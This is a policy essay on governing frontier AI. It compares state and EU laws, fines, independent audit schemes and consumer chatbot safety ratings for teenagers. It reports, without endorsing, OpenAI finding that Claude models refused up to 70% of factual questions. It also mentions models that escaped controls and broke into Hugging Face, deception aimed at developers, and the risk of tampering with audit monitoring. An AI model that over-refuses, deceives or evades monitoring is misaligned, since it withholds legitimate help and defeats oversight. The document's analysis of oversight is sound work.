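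The most common technical criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu makes this criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that it leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch an error. The criticism is mostly right, because although the order has several agencies build the benchmark together, the director makes the final decision.

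Some secrecy is sensible, because a published benchmark would give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass. These risks don't justify hiding the rules on who must take part, how long a review lasts or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. She also proposes that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take more time, but it would be a good use of outside experts, who could check classified work without making it public.

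The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that a major developer might refuse to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the danger, and that the order came with no new money.

### What binding laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that apply to frontier developers whether or not they cooperate.

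| Law | What large developers must publish or report | Who can fine | Who can block a release | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model; serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | Nobody | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | Nobody | From 1 January 2027 |
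| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to New York, with independent audits from 2028 | The state | Nobody | From the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Summary of training data for the public; technical documents and serious incidents for the regulator | European Commission | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California's law requires it to report how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none can say so and launch. The duty to report incidents is also limited. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that clause would not have covered the break-ins of summer 2026. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only where this clearly increases the risk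 of a catastrophe.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done in California. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. New York, like California, ended up with a duty to disclose rather than a power over releases. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers.

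State laws also may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws on AI, and Congress could override them.

Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act lets a regulator take a model off the market. Companies do not need approval before a launch. But if the European Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply to general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

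### Where experts enter European law

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how, an omission that Hadfield and Clark criticize. The Commission asked independent experts to supply the missing detail. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted a code of practice with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they obey the law, while those that don't must show this in some other way.

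The code's safety chapter requires a signatory to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time of release. The signatory must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable under criteria it has written in advance.

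Much of this resembles the Partnership on AI's checklist but, unlike the Partnership, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still binds Meta. The code probably gives independent experts the most formal influence they have over frontier models anywhere, although each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

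The act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the testing, but it does not have to act. Still, the experts who send alerts are separate from the officials who decide how to respond, which avoids the main fault in the American order.

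### How large the fines are

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation can't exceed $1 million. A company at that threshold earns

$500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $1.37 million a day

so the largest first fine is about 73% of one day's revenue, or what the company earns in 17 and a half hours. Later violations can cost up to $3 million, a little over two days' revenue. California's limit is also $1 million per violation.

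The EU sets its maximum for general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year is

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days

of revenue. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. For a smaller company, the €15 million amounts to more than 11 days. The next table uses dollars for New York and euros for the EU.

| Yearly revenue | Largest first fine in New York | Time to earn it | Largest EU fine | Time to earn it |
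|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $1 million | 17.5 hours | €15 million | 11 days |
| 5 billion | $1 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | €150 million | 11 days |
| 50 billion | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | €1.5 billion | 11 days |

The invented company from the earlier comparison of the four views stood to gain $40 million by releasing a faulty model at once, and faced a 10% chance of losing $300 million, an expected loss of $30 million. A $1 million fine would raise the expected loss to $30.1 million, so the company would still release. The fine would have to exceed $100 million for the expected loss to be larger than the gain. The EU's maximum fine is that large for any company with a turnover above about $3.3 billion, but it would change the decision only if the regulator imposed the maximum whenever the fault came to light, and regulators often impose much less.

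New York's maximum fine is too small to make a large developer delay a model that it wants to sell. Small fines still have some use, because a company may break several rules at once, and a finding that it misled the state could help people who sue it.

Losing the product costs more than any of these fines. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5, its newest public model, for about 18 days, while the EU's largest fine equals 11 days of revenue. The comparison is rough, because the fine is a share of all the company's revenue and many Fable customers could switch to an older Claude model, but it helps explain why both companies complied within hours or days.

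### What quick action costs

The American government acted quickly, and Fable was withdrawn about a day after Jassy called Bessent. No state law could have worked at that speed, because the attorney general would have had to prove a violation and could then only have asked for money. The Commission usually begins by requesting documents, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. A government with real evidence of an imminent attack would want something closer to the American method.

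But the method was fast partly because officials skipped steps that might have corrected a mistake. Kessler told the House committee that several agencies had not reviewed the letter, and that the rules did not require them to. Anthropic said officials gave it only verbal evidence. The public learned the letter's contents only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Expert bodies are slower and cannot compel anyone, but METR and UK AISI publish much of their reasoning, so other people can find faults in it.

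Unpublished rules also make favouritism hard for outsiders to detect. The Center for American Progress, which leans towards the Democrats, gives the example of a president who, before an election, lets the Republican National Committee use a new model as a "trusted partner" but keeps the Democrats out. Nothing suggests this has happened.

Anthropic had particular reason to suspect a political motive. In a contract dispute, it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and named it a supply chain risk. A federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's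 Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

That ruling was about the Pentagon's designation and does not show that the export controls were also retaliation. The government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, although its relations with that company were much better. Herrera and Nolan also report a more ordinary reason for officials to distrust Anthropic, which had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials may well have both had real security concerns and disliked the company.

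The government's technical capacity is also doubtful. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of "no hiring of experts" and an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models in a Politico interview reported by PYMNTS. The June order does not mention CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of frontier models. A source told Axios that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. CAISI still tested both Fable and GPT-5.6, with help from each developer's engineers. The government therefore has some of the same dependence on companies that limits private testers, and it may need a company's staff to understand whether it should use its power to order that company to stop.

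### Proposals for stronger powers

In June, Anthropic complained about the procedure, but in the same statement it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the plan, frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a dangerous training run. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is at least four times the 14-day limit Anthropic applies to itself. Amodei opposes a general pause.

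The plan would give expert bodies much of what they now lack. METR can work inside Anthropic because the company invited it, but under such a law a developer could not refuse to have evaluators. Acting during training would also help, because a company has less money at stake before it has a finished product and a launch date. It would also be harder, because officials would have to judge an unfinished model. The plan's value would depend on who chooses the evaluators and what evidence would justify a block. If the developer chose them, the law would add little to what Anthropic already does.

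The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would keep most of the speed of the June directive and correct its worst feature, the lack of any requirement to show evidence. The executive branch would still make the technical judgment, so the law would also need to specify which experts the president must consult.

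Several federal bills contain parts of these ideas. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act deal with suspending and shutting down models. The Congressional Research Service lists two others. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

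## Whether independent audits can give private experts real authority

Amodei's plan for frontier developers and several existing laws and agreements depend on outsiders examining the companies. They mostly call this an independent audit, in which an outsider judges whether a company meets a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. If companies had to accept audits and lost something valuable by failing them, private experts would have authority they lack when they test models by invitation.

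### How an audit differs from a test

A test measures something about a model, but an auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. SecureBio could report how rarely one version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused dangerous requests, but no agreed standard set the refusal rate at which a model fails. An auditor also needs to read internal records and question staff, as well as try out the model. The auditor then gives an opinion that people outside the company can use, though it matters only if a bad one has consequences.

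*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for doing this in AI. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became common.

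Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many models, and the riskiest may be one that customers never see. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were working inside OpenAI, so even a perfect test of the public ChatGPT would not have revealed the danger. A company may also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may contribute to the same harm when it runs as part of a multi-step agent. A company with a well-protected product may still guard its weights badly, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

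For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware and how its managers decide on a release. This seems right, because most of the serious incidents of 2026 began inside companies or during tests.

### Four levels of assurance

AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

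| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | The main models in more depth; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Faults outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
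| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; any relevant record, decision or employee; live monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Ways of cheating that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

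An AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks that there was no evidence the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At this level the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and can confirm that the company followed its own rule for releasing a model. This makes AAL-2 much more useful for judging whether a safety framework affects what a company does.

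The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. It projected that AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026. METR's "employee-like access" to Anthropic, announced that October, is probably closest to AAL-2, although METR studies particular risks and does not certify that Anthropic meets a standard. The two highest levels need technology that doesn't exist yet, and the paper suggests 2027 for both if large investments begin soon.

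The lower levels assume the company is not deceiving the auditor. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI company could give auditors a safer model than the one it sells. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the two models statistically to check that they are the same, but could still miss a system the company never mentioned.

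Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse an AAL-2 audit. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in yearly revenue 0.2% of that revenue. Companies have better reason to worry about exposed trade secrets and stolen model weights. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, as teams do when one company considers buying another.

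### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments. Each company is to have:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
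- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Letting companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator creates a large loophole. A company could invite an evaluator to run a few weeks of tests, as several already do, and claim to have kept this commitment without anyone giving an opinion on the company as a whole. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices.

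The accord also has no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories allowed for some of this, writing that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

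The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. Each has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to hold a board committee meeting by then.

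This order is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. An early start could help if the auditor uses the month to learn how the company works. But the standards are the company's own, and an auditor that helped write them would later be checking its own work. The timetable also sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline and release several models before anyone gives an opinion.

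The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The four commitments include sending the auditor's report to the board committee but not publishing it. Still, the committee may be the most valuable part of the accord, because independent directors who ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim they had not known of the danger if shareholders or victims later sued.

### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

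Illinois has gone further than the White House. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Laws of this kind usually let a company hire and pay its own auditor, as SB 1047 would have done in California. SB 1047 would also have required the developer to publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed. The public value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on how much a company can withhold. The state can fine a developer that breaks the law, but nobody can block a release because of an unfavorable audit.

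A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to the public between July and November 2026. An annual auditor could check whether the company had followed its procedure for all three, but would examine most models only after customers had them. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing its decisions whenever it releases a model or has a serious incident, and monitoring the product's behaviour continuously. Of these, only a review tied to a release could regularly take place before the public gets the model.

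California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, comes close to Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators. As introduced, the bill lets the state attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer chooses whether to seek a certificate and from which organisation, and would presumably pay for the work. The certifying organisation reports every year to the attorney general and the legislature. Certification gives the developer a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by the model.

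This gives a bad opinion real consequences without banning anything, since a developer that loses its certificate also loses its legal protection. The attorney general can revoke the licence of a certifier that loses its independence. But protection from lawsuits lowers a developer's expected loss from releasing a faulty model, so a certified company has less financial reason to look for faults that its certifier missed. A private organisation's mistake might also leave an injured person without a remedy.

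In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle that covers independent verification.

### Companies that examine each other

After the September meeting, Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but none of the four commitments requires them to audit a rival.

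OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a limited version of independent auditing. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. These findings were useful, but they came after release, and neither company had to act on them. The companies tested each other's models themselves, so there was no outside auditor to choose or pay.

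Rival developers have expertise that other auditors lack, and they want to find faults. But they may exaggerate those faults, or go easy on each other because each expects to be audited next. A thorough audit would also show a competitor the company's plans, which could give away secrets and break competition law. Developers already have little trust in each other. Around the time of their joint tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it kept access open for safety testing. Nuclear operators do review one another's plants, but they compete less directly than AI developers do.

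### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for their clients

In most of these schemes, the audited company would choose and pay its auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for some plants and compared them with the rest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

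The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

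The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the study for the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

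The ordinary audits turned out to be almost worthless. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants under the old system met the legal limit, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Even if every plant that really met the limit got a clean report, the share of clean reports that were correct could be no more than

0.41 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 44%

A clean report raised the chance that a plant met the limit from 41% to at most 44%. These figures are rough because pollution varies from day to day, but someone who ignored the audits would have lost very little.

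Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues also found that auditing firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

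The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also made the effect look larger, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The improvement is modest, but few studies of auditing show any effect on the harm that audits are meant to reduce.

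The regulator's powers were probably essential, because more honest reports might have changed little if nobody had acted on them. In the year before the study, about a quarter of the plants were cited for violations and about a tenth had their water or electricity cut off. The regulator punished the worst offenders most severely, which would explain why those plants cleaned up most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the experiment's changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. The plants were mostly textile factories in two industrial regions, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply elsewhere.

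### How the AI schemes compare

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What follows a bad opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator may fine or close the plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | The regulator may fine or close the plant |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The board committee should see that faults are fixed; no penalty |
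| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | No block on release |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors | METR can publish its conclusions; no penalty |

The AI schemes mostly resemble Gujarat's old system, and the White House accord is weaker than that system because no regulator can act on the reports. Anthropic doesn't pay for METR's work, which is an advantage, but it can still end the arrangement. None of the schemes is known to include random assignment or surprise checks on the auditor's results. AVERI wants someone other than the audited company to pay, but requires this only from AAL-3 upwards. Gujarat's experience is a reason to require it from the start, since certification and rotation had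 not kept auditors honest there.

A fund financed by all the large developers could pay auditors at a fixed rate, and a public body could assign them. Random assignment would work less well with six or so companies and a handful of qualified auditors than with hundreds of textile plants, because every auditor would soon have worked with every company. Back-checks would be easier to copy. UK AISI or CAISI could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests and publish how often the results agreed. This would catch an auditor who never ran a test, but it could not show whether the auditor was right that a safeguard was good enough, because most AI risks have no legal limit to compare results with, as pollution does.

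### Whether audits are ready

The main technical objection to auditing AI now is the lack of agreed limits. AVERI replies that auditors can begin with a company's own claims and safety framework and check whether it did what it promised. That would be worthwhile, because outsiders have often found no evidence either way. But a company can write an easy rule and get a clean opinion for following it. For example, an auditor could truthfully have certified that Grok 4.1 met xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty. Private standards are appearing, including one for AI safety audits from the start-up AIUC, which Deutscher says several prominent AI companies helped develop. Industry advice makes a standard more practical and probably less strict, so auditors should also be free to criticise the standard itself.

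Few people can do the work, too. The six signatories of the accord had four weeks after the timetable was published to hire auditors, and METR, the most obvious candidate, refuses payment from AI companies. Established accounting firms know how to gather evidence and question managers, but few of their staff could judge a test for dangerous biology. Brundage and colleagues propose teams that combine specialists from several organisations, with accreditation for each speciality. That could work, though their proposed waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates in the first years. Fewer independent audits would be better than rushing unqualified auditors into every company.

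The most serious objection is that a certificate may falsely reassure people, as the clean reports in Gujarat did. A customer who reads that a model is "independently audited" won't know whether the auditor spent three weeks with one version or two years inside the company. The assurance levels are meant to prevent this, and AVERI also wants each report to list its assumptions and to become invalid when they change. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This nonprofit would be modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

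These are good replies if somebody enforces them. AVERI thinks large customers and insurers could do some of the enforcing without a new law, by refusing to buy from or insure a developer that lacks a current audit. Some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI, so the threat is believable. A government could also demand a current audit when it buys AI systems. But a developer worth a trillion dollars may go without insurance, and a customer who urgently wants the newest model may not wait for an audit.

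## Expert influence on chatbots, health tools and other consumer applications

Audits of every frontier developer would still miss most of the products people use. Thousands of other firms build applications on those developers' models and launch them without any outside evaluation, and an application can be dangerous even if the underlying model passed its tests.

### How a tested model becomes an unsafe product

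In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the toymaker FoloToy had built on an OpenAI model. The bear talked about sexual fetishes and told testers where to find knives and matches. Kumma was among the AI toys that failed consumer groups' tests that month, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find AI Chatbots and Toys Unsafe for Children*. Within days FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and OpenAI cut off the company's access, but the bear was soon back on sale.

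OpenAI had tested its model as a general assistant, not as a toy for small children. The audience, instructions and data that an application maker chooses can make a model's otherwise harmless behavior harmful. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users is mildly annoying for an adult planning a holiday but dangerous for a 14-year-old who describes a plan to stop eating.

How long people use the product matters too. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful reply once in every 1,000 (an invented figure), and that its failures are independent. A tester who sends ten messages has about a 1% chance of seeing one. For a teenager who sends 500 over a few weeks, the chance is

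1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

Real chatbots may do worse than this, because they fail more often as a conversation goes on. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab found that chatbots' performance on teenagers' mental health problems "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*.

AI therapy apps often advertise clinical oversight, but Common Sense Media found that they were frequently no safer than general chatbots. Its *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps, covering 13 conditions. Risk ratings depend on the use being judged. Common Sense Media rated Claude "minimal risk" in 2024, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). A year later it included Claude among four chatbots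 that posed an "unacceptable" risk when teenagers used them for mental health support. Anthropic had changed its models in between, but the narrower question probably explains much of the difference.

### Rating chatbots for teenagers

Common Sense Media is best known for age-rating films for parents. Its testers assess chatbots by posing as teenagers and discussing subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and homework. The California School Boards Association explained to districts in *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health* that an "unacceptable" rating means harm is too likely and its consequences too serious.

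| Product | Assessed | Rating for under-18s | What the company did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and similar companions | April 2025 | Unacceptable | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 |
| Meta AI | August 2025 | Unacceptable | Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in early 2026 |
| ChatGPT | October 2025 | High risk | OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026 |
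| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | October 2025 | Unacceptable | OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026 |
| Grok | January 2026 | Not safe for teens | No known change in response |
| ChatGPT for Teens | October 2026 | Unacceptable | OpenAI disputed the findings |

The last column can't be read as a list of successes, because The Next Web reported that Sora used enormous computing resources for the revenue it earned, which explains its closure better than a bad rating does.

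Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens most thoroughly. OpenAI launched this version on 18 August 2026, and the institute wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it had not yet been able to test it. But it had tested ordinary ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could later run the same prompts on the same kinds of account. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts in total. The teen version is a set of instructions, settings and classifiers rather than a separate model, so the comparison should show what the application adds. The comparison would be less reliable if the underlying model also changed, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

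The chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer a teenager to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old girl, wrote that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and 15 minutes later her linked parent account had received no alert (Fowler, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, 2026). Overall, the test's 450 prompts triggered only two parent alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

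OpenAI replied that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that the alerts depend on a user's history. Both explanations fit the results, because an account that is weeks old has also had time to finish linking. Repeating the test a day after linking would show which is right.

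OpenAI's other answers are weaker. It said it was now showing hotline information to more under-18 users, but that doesn't reveal how many teenagers in crisis it missed. It also confirmed that it intentionally lets teenagers leave Study Mode during hours their parents have set aside for study, though a parent might reasonably have expected otherwise.

The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed to back a joint California ballot measure on children and AI. The harsh verdict nine months later suggests that this relationship did not make the tests more lenient, at least in this case. The institute's executive director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that "we're recommending that teens don't use it" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI defended the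 product instead of withdrawing it.

### Lawsuits, statutes and expert advice

Experts had been recommending changes for some time before companies made the largest ones. In early 2025 the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to look into chatbots that posed as therapists. In April, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots such as Character.AI. In June the American Psychological Association advised developers to build different safeguards for adolescents than for adults.

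Character.AI announced that restriction six months later, on 29 October 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company a year earlier over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families had since sued too. In September, the FTC had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. The day before the announcement, two US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Character.AI cited news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents as its reasons for the change.

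California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October, doesn't ban minors, so it can't fully explain Character.AI's decision. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The experts may have helped determine what Character.AI did, but the lawsuits and the threat of a national ban probably determined when it acted.

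The timing of OpenAI's parental controls also suggests that the courts had an influence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company on 26 August. Within a week, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released in late September. It had consulted experts about the controls, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), so their advice could have shaped the details. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters shortly before a child-safety trial in New Mexico.

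Attorneys general have since added to the pressure. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the company launched its teen version in August, and eight more states sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The October suits came too late to have caused that launch, but they give OpenAI a stronger reason to fix the teen version's faults than another bad rating would.

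Experts can also influence chatbots through the law. A plaintiff can use a published assessment to argue that a company knew of the danger, and legislators can cite one to justify a bill. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced SB 243, cited the Grok assessment when he argued that California needed its chatbot law, according to *'Among the worst we've seen'*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Common Sense Media also campaigns for state laws. It sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He had also vetoed the bill that the CAIS Action Fund sponsored.

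### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

OpenAI also has its own panel of outside experts, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. It introduced the council's eight members on 14 October 2025, a month after the FTC began its inquiry. OpenAI had already mentioned the council on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, so the inquiry did not prompt its creation. The members advise on products and policy, but OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". None of them specialized in suicide prevention, as *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out, which is a strange gap given the Raine lawsuit.

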